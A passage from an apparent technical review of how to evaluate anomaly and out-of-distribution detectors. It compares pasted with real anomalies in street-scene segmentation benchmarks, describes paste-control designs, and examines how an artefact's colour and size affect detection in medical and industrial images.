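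Scoring pasted familiar objects separately is also more informative than adding them to the test. The combined AP mixes false alarms on pasted cars with those on kerbs and shop windows, and adding the cars changes the proportion of anomalous pixels.

### Familiar objects drawn by an image generator

De Jorge and colleagues also inpainted objects from six familiar classes into POC's scenes and labelled them normal, so that a detector that flags everything generated would raise false alarms. They report only overall scores, not a separate result for these objects. On the Cityscapes version of POC, the detector Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 0.5% after further training with pasted COCO objects. After further training with inpainted objects of the same classes, it had an AP of 94.7% and an FPR95 of 0.4%.

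The AP of 94% probably rules out the simplest form of cheating, in which a detector gives every inpainted pixel the same high score and every other pixel a lower one. Such a detector's precision, and therefore its AP, would equal the share of inpainted pixels that belong to anomalies. If each of the 31 kinds of object (25 anomalous and six familiar) covered the same total area, its AP would be 25/31, or 81%. It could reach 94% only if familiar objects made up 6% or less of the inpainted pixels. The researchers do not give that share, but with six kinds of familiar object, including buses, it is probably above 6%.

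The problem could still be present in a weaker form. FPR95 is measured over all normal pixels, and inpainted cars and people make up few of them. If they made up 0.5% of the normal pixels, a detector could flag four fifths of them and still have an FPR95 of 0.4%, provided it raised no other false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers would need to publish the share of pixels flagged in familiar inpainted objects and, at the same threshold, in familiar objects from the original photograph.

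### Building a paste control

The familiar and unfamiliar objects should come from the same collection of photographs, have outlines of the same quality, and go through the same resizing, colour correction and blending in the same order. For example, a street test with Pascal sheep would use Pascal people or bicycles as the familiar objects. The familiar objects should not come from images used to train the primary model or the detector. Before seeing any scores, the tester should remove any familiar objects that look unusual, such as a person in ski clothes.

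Each scene then produces three images: the untouched photograph, one with a sheep, and one with a familiar object in the same place. The two objects should cover a similar number of pixels. People and bicycles are easier to match to a sheep than cars are, because a car shrunk to a sheep's area looks unrealistically small. Matching the objects' contrast with the background also helps, because a white sheep on dark asphalt has a much sharper outline than a person in a grey coat, even if the same program pasted both.

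Both edited images and the untouched one need the same file format and compression. Otherwise, a detector may react to differences in how the files were saved rather than to anything in the scene.

#### Changing the blending

Next, the tester makes several versions of each image, keeping the object, scene and position fixed and changing only the blending. A hard edge, a feathered edge and an inpainted border are a useful set. The tester can add Poisson blending if they check each result.

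If the scores of the sheep and the people both fall when the edge becomes softer, the detector was reacting to the edge. If only the sheep's score falls, the softer blending may have removed part of what makes a sheep recognisable, or the detector may react to hard edges only around unfamiliar objects. Softening the edge over one or two pixels leaves most of the sheep intact, so a large fall in its score suggests that the detector was reacting to the edge.

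#### Removing an object and putting it back

A familiar object that was already in the photograph allows a stricter test, because its content and position can stay the same. Simply cutting out a pedestrian and pasting her back changes no pixels, however soft the mask, because the compositing formula then mixes the photograph with itself.

The tester therefore has to remove the pedestrian first, by filling the hole with inpainted road, and then paste her into the filled scene. The pixels at her edge now mix with generated road, as they would in a real insertion. This gives three images to compare:

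1. The original photograph, which shows how the detector scores this pedestrian without any editing.
2. The photograph with the pedestrian removed, where a high score in the filled area is a reaction to generated texture or to a badly filled hole.
3. The photograph with the pedestrian restored, where any rise over the original is a reaction to the insertion.

To test resizing as well, the tester can shrink the pedestrian and enlarge her again before putting her back. This procedure does not test for mismatched cameras, because she returns to her own photograph, so the tester still needs the control with pasted people.

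#### Training a classifier to find edits

A small classifier can show whether the images contain traces of pasting that a network could use. The tester trains it to distinguish pasted people from people originally in the scene, using crops of similar size. The tester must leave out the sheep, because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise them. The classifier must also be tested on objects and scenes that were not used to train it.

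If the classifier has an AUROC of 95% on the new crops, the pasting is easy to detect, but this does not prove that the anomaly detector uses the same traces. The tester can check by comparing the classifier's score with the anomaly score for each pasted person. If the people with the highest classifier scores also get the highest anomaly scores, and size and contrast don't explain both, the detector probably relies on the pasting.

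An AUROC near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier can find edits. It should first be tested on hard-edged cut-outs, which it ought to detect. Even if it does, a larger network may find traces that the small classifier misses.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester pastes 200 sheep and 200 people into street scenes, matched in size and position, and counts an object as flagged if the detector marks at least half of its pixels. For comparison, the tester also checks 200 people who were already in the photographs. The threshold is the same for all three groups.

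| Objects | Flagged with a hard edge | Flagged with a feathered edge |
|---|---|---|
| People already in the photograph | 4% | 4% |
| Pasted people | 34% | 12% |
| Pasted sheep | 82% | 76% |

With hard edges, pasting raises the share of people the detector flags from 4% to 34%, so its response to insertion is 30 percentage points. It flags sheep pasted in the same way 48 points more often than pasted people, and this difference is its response to novelty. If we treat the objects as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±8 points, so the detector clearly reacts to more than the pasting.

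The tester might now try to predict what percentage of real sheep the detector would flag by subtracting the 30 points from 82%, which gives 52%. With feathered edges, however, the response to insertion is only eight points, and the same subtraction gives 68%. The two predictions should agree, because real sheep have no pasted edge. Since they don't, simple subtraction does not fit this detector.

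Subtraction works only if pasting adds the same number of points whatever the object. But if a detector would have flagged most sheep anyway, the pasted edge can add only the few it would have missed. It makes more sense here to work with the share of objects that are not flagged. With hard edges, this share falls from 96% for people already in the photograph to 66% for pasted people, so pasting multiplies it by 66/96, or 0.69. Among pasted sheep, 18% are not flagged. Without the pasting, the figure would be 18% divided by 0.69, or 26%, so the detector would flag 74% of real sheep.

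With feathered edges, pasting multiplies the unflagged share by 88/96, or 0.92, and 24% divided by 0.92 is again 26%. The two versions now agree, as they should if the edge and the unfamiliar object trigger the detector independently. Real results will rarely agree this closely, but a large disagreement is a reason not to use either prediction.

#### When the comparison fails

If the detector flags 97% of the pasted people and 99% of the pasted sheep, both rates are too close to 100% to show much difference, even if the sheep's anomaly scores are much higher. Raising the threshold helps. The tester can also calculate an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, with the pasted sheep as anomalies and the pasted people as normal. A detector that reacts only to the insertion should get about 50%.

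An AUROC above 50% can still mislead if the sheep have stronger traces of pasting than the people, which could happen because woolly outlines are harder to cut out cleanly. Comparing only pairs with similar contrast and outline quality reduces this problem, as does checking that the edit classifier detects both kinds of cut-out equally often.

The most serious failure occurs when the detector needs both clues together. It might flag a sheep with a hard edge, but ignore the same kind of edge around a person because it recognises people, and ignore an unedited sheep because the fleece looks enough like a pale wall. The control with pasted people would then show only a small response to insertion, and both calculations would make most of the result look like a response to novelty, even though the detector misses real sheep. Changing the blending may reveal this, if the sheep's scores fall sharply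 as the edge softens while the people's scores barely change. With photographs of real sheep, the tester can check directly by removing each sheep, putting it back, and seeing whether the detector finds it only after the edit.

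## Comparing pasted objects with real anomalies

People use pasted-object tests to choose between detectors, which makes sense only if the detector that does better on pasted objects also does better on real anomalies. Bevandić and colleagues had only eight photographs of real animals, too few to rank detectors. Larger sets of real anomalies now exist, and researchers have run many of the same detectors on both pasted objects and real anomalies.

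### The real test sets

Lost and Found is the closest to Cityscapes, because Pinggera and colleagues staged their obstacles in front of the same camera setup, but its scenes are mostly small residential roads, industrial areas and large car parks. The original labels cover only the obstacles and a rough outline of the road, and they count children and bicycles as obstacles, although Cityscapes has classes for both. Blum and colleagues therefore removed the sequences with children and bicycles and labelled the rest of each remaining image, which gave them 100 public and 275 hidden images from separate locations. Chan and colleagues made their own cleaned version with 1,043 of the original 1,203 test images, while *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) puts the test set at 1,068 images. A published score on "Lost and Found" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

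RoadAnomaly, which Lis and colleagues released in 2019, consists of 60 photographs from the web. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) counts seven main categories of anomaly in it, including animals and unknown types of vehicle. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) describes a large gap between these photographs and Cityscapes, and treats the set as a test of how well a detector generalises.

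SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two parts. RoadAnomaly21 extends the older RoadAnomaly dataset. Of its 100 test images, 68 are new and about 32 come from RoadAnomaly, so good scores on both datasets are not independent evidence. For RoadObstacle21, researchers placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland. Only the road counts towards the score. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) classes both parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan as containing only real anomalies. The light, shadows and edges are real, but in RoadObstacle21, as in Lost and Found, researchers still chose the objects and where to put them.

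*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues) presents ISSU, a dataset of photographs of crowded Indian roads released in 2025. It has about 3,400 training images and two test sets. The "static" test images come from the same kind of source as the training images, whereas the "temporal" ones are frames from short clips shot on a cheap dashboard camera. The labels cover the 19 Cityscapes classes as well as anomalies, so a tester can also measure the primary model's accuracy. Anomalies include tyres, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes, but only on the road or within about two metres of it. Auto-rickshaws have no Cityscapes class either, but they are so common on these roads that the researchers marked them void.

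| Test set | Images | Source | Anomalous share of all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static (pasted) | 1,000 | Cityscapes photographs | 2.1% |
| Lost and Found, Fishyscapes version | 275 | Cityscapes camera setup, other German streets | 0.23% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Web | 9.9% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Web, worldwide | 13.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Germany and Switzerland, including night and snow | 0.12% |
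| ISSU, static | 980 | Indian roads | 2.2% |
| ISSU, temporal | 1,140 | Indian roads, dashboard camera | 1.2% |

### The original Fishyscapes ranking

In 2019, Blum and colleagues ran eleven variants of their methods on both Static and Lost and Found. They included Lost and Found partly to identify methods that detect the editing instead of the anomaly.

| Method | AP on Static | Rank | AP on Lost and Found | Rank |
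|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, minimum over layers | 62.1% | 1 | 4.3% | 5 |
| Feature density, weighted average of layers | 57.2% | 2 | 4.7% | 4 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7% | 3 | 9.8% | 3 |
| Void as an extra class | 45.0% | 4 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Similarity to the nearest training features | 44.0% | 5 | 3.5% | 6 |
| Feature density, one layer | 40.9% | 6 | 3.0% | 7 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3% | 7 | 34.3% | 1 |
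| Training for uncertain predictions on void | 27.5% | 8 | 1.7% | 10 |
| Nearest training features, compared by class | 15.8% | 9 | 0.8% | 11 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4% | 10 | 2.9% | 8 |
| Softmax score | 12.9% | 11 | 1.8% | 9 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With n methods and a difference of d between each method's two ranks,

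ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences in the table add up to 78, so ρ is 1 − 468/1,320, or about 0.65. The pasted objects therefore separated strong methods from weak ones to some extent, but did not reveal the best method for real anomalies. The best method on Static came fifth on Lost and Found, and the best on Lost and Found came seventh on Static.

Eleven methods are too few for a precise estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 0.9, and even that interval assumes the variants are independent, although three use the same density method. The ranks on Lost and Found could also easily change, because the methods in fourth to eighth place are less than two points apart.

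Much of the disagreement comes from Dirichlet DeepLab, without which the correlation rises to 0.78. This network predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities and is trained to make that distribution narrow for known classes and flat for void pixels. Blum and colleagues observed that it was better than the other methods at telling anomalies from streets that merely looked new. But on Lost and Found, catching 95% of the anomalous pixels meant wrongly flagging 47.4% of the street pixels. This false-positive rate, called FPR95, was the worst of the ten variants for which they could measure it. The network apparently gave its highest scores to real obstacles but scored other obstacles as low as much of the street.

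When those ten variants are ranked by FPR95, which does not depend on the anomalous share, the correlation between the two sets is 0.52. The difference in that share therefore cannot be the only reason the rankings differ.

### Why the rankings differ

Static and Lost and Found differ in the size of their anomalies as well as in whether they are pasted. An average Static image has about 45,000 anomalous pixels. In the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, Chan and colleagues measured an average obstacle size of 0.13% of the image, or roughly 2,700 pixels at full resolution. A method that works on a coarse grid of features may easily find a large sheep but miss a small box, whether or not they were pasted.

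The streets in Static and Lost and Found also differ. Blum and colleagues saw many false alarms in Lost and Found where the scene looked unlike Cityscapes, for instance from the detector with void as an extra class. The primary model also mislabelled parts of those scenes. The real obstacles lie on the road, whereas many Static objects do not. Because all of these differences accompany the change in the objects' realism, a feature-based method's lower score on Lost and Found does not show that it had been detecting signs of pasting.

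A tester could separate the effect of the streets from the effect of pasting by using the Lost and Found frames that contain no obstacle. The tester would paste the same cut-outs, scaled to the sizes of the real obstacles, onto the road in both these frames and Cityscapes scenes. The difference between the two sets of results would measure the effect of the streets. Comparing results for the cut-outs and the real obstacles in the Lost and Found streets would measure the effect of pasting, as long as the objects were of similar kinds.

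### Detectors in 2026

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares more recent detectors on the public validation images of both benchmarks. These results are not the official leaderboard standings, which depend on hidden images, and the Static validation set has only 30 images. The table shows the nine entries with an AP above 50% on both Static and Lost and Found, plus the softmax score for comparison.

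| Detector | Trained on pasted objects | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 95.2% | 69.4% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| RPL | Yes | 92.5% | 70.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.1% | 58.8% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 76.2% | 69.8% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| RbA, with outlier exposure | Yes | 75.5% | 70.8% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
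| SynBoost | No | 66.4% | 60.6% | 25.6% | 31.0% |
| Yan and Elger, with anomaly prompts | No | 65.4% | 75.0% | 31.6% | 11.2% |
| Yan and Elger, without them | No | 65.4% | 67.4% | 31.6% | 11.2% |
| RbA | No | 59.1% | 61.0% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Softmax score | No | 14.2% | 6.0% | 34.1% | 45.6% |

The Spearman correlation between the two AP columns is 0.66 across all 14 entries that Yan and Elger list, almost the same as in 2019, but only 0.04 among the nine strong entries. Most of the overall agreement therefore comes from separating good detectors from poor ones, which is much easier than choosing among the good ones. Some of the drop in correlation is expected because the nine entries cover a narrower range of scores, and an estimate from so few entries is very rough.

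Results on the two sets match more closely when measured by FPR95. The detectors in the first five rows have the lowest FPR95 on both sets, and the correlation across all 14 entries is 0.74. For a car that has to catch nearly every anomaly, testing on the pasted images would have picked out the right five detectors but not ranked them correctly.

Those five were all trained on pasted objects. On Static, every detector trained this way has a higher AP than every detector that wasn't, including the entries not shown here. On Lost and Found, the detector with the highest AP was not trained on pasted objects. Yan and Elger attribute the advantage on Static to its synthetic images, which resemble the training examples.

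Their own detector also shows how an object's position can affect the ranking. It looks for gaps in the area that the primary model has marked as road. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the Cityscapes classes, and the detector dismisses any gap that CLIP confidently matches to one of them. Adding descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised the AP on Lost and Found by almost eight points but left the AP on Static unchanged. The extra step can only help with objects on the road, and many Static objects are elsewhere.

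#### Agreement between real sets

A correlation of 0.66 between pasted and real objects is hard to judge without knowing how well two sets of real objects agree. Yan and Elger give AP for ten entries on Static, Lost and Found and the validation images of both parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Calculated from those scores, the Spearman correlations are:

| | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
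|---|---|---|---|
| Static (pasted) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Lost and Found | | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | | | 0.66 |

On average, the rankings on the real sets correlate somewhat better with each other than with the ranking on Static. But Static predicts the ranking on Lost and Found about as well as RoadObstacle21 does, and better than RoadAnomaly21 does. Testing on real anomalies from one place evidently doesn't guarantee the same ranking on real anomalies from another. The validation sets for RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 have only 10 and 30 images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between these correlations mean little.

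The scores of individual detectors vary widely between datasets. PEBAL has an AP of 92% on Static but 53% on RoadAnomaly21 and 10% on RoadObstacle21. Maskomaly, which analyses regions proposed by an already trained primary model, has only 53% on Static but the highest AP in the table on RoadAnomaly21, at 94%. Anyone who chose PEBAL over Maskomaly because of their results on Static would have picked the worse detector for both parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

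Small differences between the leading methods are unreliable even on a single dataset. On Lost and Found, the AP values of RbA with outlier exposure, RPL, DenseHybrid and Mask2Anomaly lie within 1.4 points of each other. But when de Jorge and colleagues trained RPL on pasted COCO objects using its original code, its AP on that dataset was 58.4%, 12 points below the figure Yan and Elger give.

### The same objects in different streets

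De Jorge and colleagues built their three POC test sets from the same list of anomalies to separate the difficulty of the objects from that of the scene. Besides Cityscapes, they used IDD, a collection of Indian street scenes, and ACDC, a collection of scenes at night and in bad weather. The results below are for Mask2Anomaly and RPL, each trained on Cityscapes, before and after further training with pasted COCO objects.

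| Detector | Measure | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly, before | AP | 35.4% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| | FPR95 | 13.1% | 12.0% | 26.7% |
| Mask2Anomaly, after | AP | 93.9% | 85.5% | 72.8% |
| | FPR95 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| RPL, before | AP | 13.8% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| | FPR95 | 44.9% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| RPL, after | AP | 88.4% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| | FPR95 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

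After the further training, both detectors scored more than 20 points of AP lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes, although the kinds of object were the same. De Jorge and colleagues report that every method does worse as the scenes differ more from Cityscapes, but in their figures Mask2Anomaly did slightly better on IDD than on Cityscapes before the further training.

They also looked at the scores of individual pixels. Anomalous pixels scored very high on every dataset they compared, but normal pixels scored higher in scenes unlike Cityscapes, including RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21. In one ACDC image, Mask2Anomaly scored the night sky particularly high. Performance therefore fell mainly because of false alarms on normal pixels, rather than missed objects.

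The change of scene also affects how the detectors compare. On Cityscapes, the trained Mask2Anomaly had a slightly lower FPR95 than the trained RPL, but on ACDC its FPR95 was more than twice RPL's. Both sets contain inpainted objects from the same list, so the change of scene is the most likely reason for the reversal.

The design does not hold everything constant. The generator draws a new sheep for each scene, in different light and possibly at a different size. The anomalies may also cover a different share of the pixels in each set, so the FPR95 figures are easier to compare than the AP figures. Indian streets contain real objects that Cityscapes has no class for, such as auto-rickshaws. A tester who copies the design should mark these void, because otherwise correct detections of them will count as false alarms.

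#### One test set, two training sets

ISSU allows the opposite comparison, in which the test photographs stay the same and the training images change. Laskar and colleagues trained one version of their detectors on ISSU's own training set and another on Cityscapes, then tested both on the same photographs of real anomalies.

| Detector | AP, trained on ISSU | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained on ISSU | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
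|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, with outlier exposure | 79.1% | 56.4% | 3.9% | 80.7% |
| UNO, with outlier exposure | 71.4% | 55.5% | 3.0% | 92.9% |
| RbA | 75.7% | 43.3% | 73.4% | 97.3% |
| PixOOD | 20.3% | 11.4% | 39.4% | 73.7% |

UNO had the lowest FPR95 when trained on images of Indian roads, but when trained on Cityscapes it fell behind PixOOD and the stronger version of RbA. PixOOD moved from third to first, though its FPR95 of 74% is too high to be useful in practice. None of the objects in these photographs were pasted, and each has the same size and position in both comparisons. Changing the training streets is therefore enough to reorder the detectors, so rankings on Static and on a real set could differ even if no detector reacts to pasting.

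The camera may also affect the scores. When trained on ISSU, RbA with outlier exposure had an AP of 79.1% on the static images but 37.7% on the dashboard-camera clips. Those clips also show different objects and have a smaller share of anomalous pixels, so the camera may explain only part of the drop.

### What each kind of result supports

De Jorge and colleagues argue that a test of the risk from anomalies should involve no change of scene from the training images, because in practice a car will drive in areas that those images represent well. On that view, a low score on RoadAnomaly21 is partly unfair, since it penalises the detector for unfamiliar countryside. Chan and colleagues object that synthetic anomalies are unrealistic and do not represent situations that arise on roads. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, test existing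 methods on RoadObstacle21 and the cleaned Lost and Found, both of which contain only real objects.

Both positions have a point, because they concern different claims. If a detector scores high on pasted objects in Cityscapes scenes and rarely raises false alarms on pasted familiar objects, that is evidence that it detects such objects on streets like those it was trained on. It doesn't show how often the detector will raise false alarms in another town or in snow. A low score also matters, because a detector that misses a large pasted sheep with a hard edge will probably miss a real one too. But the tester should first check where the misses are, because a detector that focuses on the road may lose most of its points on sheep pasted in the sky.

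A high score on real anomalies rules out insertion traces as the explanation. It supports the claim that the detector works on objects of that kind and size, with that camera and in those surroundings. A high score on RoadAnomaly21, for example, is weak evidence that a detector can spot lost cargo far ahead, because the anomalies in that dataset cover 4% of the image on average, about 30 times the share in the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found. A low score on real anomalies is harder to interpret, since the cause may be the object, its size, the street or the camera. Finding out which one requires images where only one of them changes.

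The most relevant evidence for choosing between two detectors is a set of real anomalies from the place and camera where the detector will run. If that set is too small to show which detector is better, pasting objects into ordinary images from the same camera can add evidence, provided the objects match the real anomalies in size and position. If the two tests favour different detectors, comparing the detectors' false alarms on untouched images from that camera will show whether the surroundings are responsible.

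## Varying an artefact's colour, brightness and size

A detector may find a pasted artefact in one colour and miss it in another, so a test can mislead even when the artefact matches real ones in size and position. Anthony and colleagues studied this on skin photographs, chest X-rays and factory parts. Most of the 40 methods they tested detected an artefact better when it resembled the region of interest (ROI), the part of the image that the primary model's task depends on, such as the lesion for a skin classifier.

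Researchers usually expect the opposite, that anomalies are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. Anthony and colleagues call their finding the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching.

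### Ink and colour charts on skin photographs

The researchers used 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts to train classifiers that label lesions as benign or malignant. They then tested how well each method separated 6,316 other clean photographs from photographs with ink or a colour chart.

To decide which colours were similar to the ROI, they averaged the red, green and blue values of the lesions, which gave (176, 116, 77), and measured the distance from there to each artefact's average colour. For a red chart at (222, 52, 57),

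distance = √(46² + 64² + 20²) = 81.

A black chart is at a distance of 124. The researchers set the limit for similarity at 90, so they counted red, orange and yellow charts as similar, and blue, green, black and grey ones as dissimilar. Yellow was close to the limit, at 86. They counted red ink as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on three networks.

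| Primary model | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| VGG16 | 80.0% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 79.5% | 69.4% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The effect is large for ink and small for charts. The same is true of the study's main averages, which cover both artefacts on ResNet18. AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower for dissimilar artefacts with feature-based methods, which read the network's hidden layers, and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based methods, which use its output or the layer just before it. Splitting these averages by artefact, using the published scores, gives:

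| Methods | Drop for ink | Drop for charts |
|---|---|---|
| 17 feature-based | 12.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 13 confidence-based | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

The two groups of methods therefore differ only on ink, where Anthony and colleagues had 2,342 photographs in other colours but only 22 in red. All the methods and networks were tested on those same 22, so their agreement adds little evidence. The red marks may also have been larger, or have come from a different clinic. The effect for charts is smaller but better established, because it rests on 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar images.

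An AUROC close to 100% can still hide a difference that matters in use. With a threshold that rejects a fifth of the clean photographs, the Mahalanobis score on ResNet18 missed 0.5% of the similar charts and 1.4% of the dissimilar ones. At the same setting, a nearest-neighbour method missed 24% of the red ink and 57% of the other ink.

The choice of colour can also change which detector looks better. On red ink, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 77.0% and the softmax score 69.8%. On the other colours, the softmax score did better, with 68.7% against 63.6%. Someone who tested only red ink would have chosen the Mahalanobis score, although nearly all the ink in the collection is purple or black.

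The missed colours also lower a classifier's accuracy. Anthony and colleagues report in their conference slides that a ResNet18 model correctly classified 90.8% of ordinary photographs and 74.3% of those with artefacts. In their paper, purple ink lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9.

#### Exceptions

The drop varies a lot between methods. Among feature-based methods, it ranges from 1.5 to 15.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 4 (the paper incorrectly gives 1.8). DICE, a confidence-based method, detected the other ink colours slightly better than red. NAC, a feature-based method, had a drop of only 1.6 points, but it detected ink worse than chance in every colour, so its score had little room to fall. The researchers name one method that had no drop on any of the skin tests, DDPM-MSE, which reconstructs each image with a diffusion model and measures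 the error. Across all 40 methods, those better at detecting similar colours tended to have slightly larger drops.

Detection in the factory tests was also mostly better for similar colours, but the tests are very small, with 16 metal nuts and 18 pills carrying ink. On the nuts, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 69.8% for similar ink and 58.3% for dissimilar ink, with eight images of each. The first figure is uncertain by about 21 points either way, according to a standard approximation.

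The two nut inks are also almost equally far from the metal's colour, at distances of 40.9 and 45.1, and the researchers set the cutoff for a similar colour between them, at 42. Their table of distances lists blue as the similar colour, while their results list black. The colour values suggest that somebody swapped the two labels in the table, because the ink marked "black" there is the bluer one. If the mistake is in the results instead, the results for nuts contradict the main finding.

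### Recolouring the same chart

Red charts and black charts may differ in more than colour, for instance in shape or the camera that photographed them. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts, making the red, orange and yellow ones black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion. They outlined each chart and, for each of the red, green and blue channels, added a fixed amount to every pixel inside the outline, which keeps most of the texture.

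If colour causes the effect, blackening a chart should make it harder to detect, and giving it the lesion's colour should make it easier. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC changed as predicted, falling from 96.7% to 93.8% for the blackened charts and rising from 95.4% to 96.1% for those given the lesion's colour. In the published scores, blackening lowered the AUROC of 16 of the 17 feature-based methods, and using the lesion's colour raised it for 12.

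The exceptions show that the editing itself can affect detection. Residual, which measures the part of an image's features that the main directions of variation in the training data can't explain, had an AUROC of about 93% on both groups of original charts. After recolouring, its AUROC fell to 67% on the blackened charts and 70% on the lesion-coloured ones. Similarity to the lesion can't explain a drop of more than 20 points in both groups.

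One possible cause is the way the colours shift. Turning an average red chart black means subtracting 156 from red and adding 9 to green and 3 to blue. The same shift turns a white highlight on the chart bright cyan, a colour that was not there before. A tester can check for this by also recolouring some charts to a slightly different shade of their original colour. If that changes the score, the editing is partly responsible. Nobody has yet recoloured the ink, where the effect was largest.

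### Changing the brightness of the heart

The strongest evidence that the region of interest (ROI) matters comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed the training images. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area on a chest X-ray. They then darkened the heart to a third of its original brightness in every image, smoothed the edges, and trained new classifiers on the altered X-rays. They tested both sets with the same plain squares, each covering 1% of the image.

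For the models trained on ordinary hearts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell by an average of 6.31% as the square went from very bright to very dark. For those trained on darkened hearts, it fell by an average of 4.28% as the square went from very dark to very bright.

Contrast with the surroundings is an unlikely explanation. A dark square stands out less against a darkened heart than against a bright one, so darkening the heart should have made dark squares harder to detect. Instead, they became easier to detect relative to bright squares.

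The two results also give a rough estimate of how much of the advantage comes from matching the heart and how much from brightness itself. Let m be the advantage of a square that matches the heart, and b the advantage of a bright square, whatever the heart looks like. Then b + m = 6.31 for the ordinary models and m − b = 4.28 for the others, so m is about 5.3 and b about 1.0. This estimate treats the percentages as points of AUROC and assumes that both kinds of model respond equally strongly to a match.

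It is unclear whether the effect depends on which features the primary model has learned to use, or only on what its training images contain. To check that their skin classifiers relied on the lesion, the researchers used seven techniques that highlight the pixels behind a prediction, and they show three photographs in which all seven highlight the lesion. But Deep SVDD also detected dissimilar colours less well, and the primary model's learned features can't explain that result, because Deep SVDD trains its own network on normal images and never uses the primary model.

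Darkening the heart changed both the images and the model, so it can't show whether the advantage of bright squares comes from the images or the task. A cleaner test would train two models on identical X-rays, one to assess the heart and one to find fluid around the lungs. If bright squares have the same advantage with both models, the images are the cause.

### How a large change can produce a small score

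Anthony and colleagues offer an explanation for feature-based methods that the Mahalanobis score illustrates well. To calculate the score, a tester takes the feature maps from one layer of the primary model and averages each map over all positions, which turns the image into a list of numbers, z. The training images of each class c give an average list μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Then

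score = minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

If the features vary independently, the squared distance is the sum of each feature's squared shift divided by its variance. Suppose two features have variances of 100 and 1. An artefact that shifts the first feature by 10 adds 10²/100 = 1 to the squared distance. An artefact that shifts the second by 3 adds 3²/1 = 9. The smaller shift gets the higher anomaly score because normal images vary little in the second feature.

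The researchers propose that an artefact's colour mainly affects features that already vary widely among normal images. If so, a black mark could change the features a lot and still score lower than a red one.

To test this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features of the training images vary most. They measured how well each direction separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colour, and compared that with the direction's variance. The Spearman correlation was 0.47 in one early layer of ResNet18. Colour differences therefore tend to lie along high-variance directions, but many directions don't fit the pattern, and the correlation alone doesn't show that this causes the missed detections.

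Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) propose a related mechanism in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. They argue that a model trained on one kind of image compresses its features into the few directions that separate its classes, and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change in the images. If so, an artefact would barely move the features. A tester can distinguish the two explanations by measuring how far the artefact moves the features before dividing by the variance.

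The averaging step also helps explain why size matters. Suppose an artefact changes a feature by 50 wherever it appears. The average changes by 0.5 if the artefact covers 1% of the positions, and by 5 if it covers 10%. With a variance of 1, the squared distance rises by 0.25 for the smaller artefact and by 25 for the larger one. Large artefacts can therefore be easy to detect in any colour. Anthony and colleagues left out charts covering 10% of the image or more because the methods detected them almost perfectly whatever their colour.

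### Two attempts to reduce the effect

If certain directions cause the problem, a tester can remove them before calculating the score. Anthony and colleagues took the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours and removed them from the features by projection:

new features = (I − UUᵀ) × old features,

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the five directions.

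Removing information can improve detection because it also removes noise. In the example with two features, an artefact that causes both shifts raises the squared distance by 10. If the features follow a normal distribution, the squared distance of normal images has a standard deviation of 2, so the rise is 5 standard deviations. Without the first feature, the squared distance rises by 9, but its standard deviation falls to 1.4, so the rise is 6.4 standard deviations.

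The table shows the AUROC on ink before and after projection.

| Method | Red, before | Other colours, before | Red, after | Other colours, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
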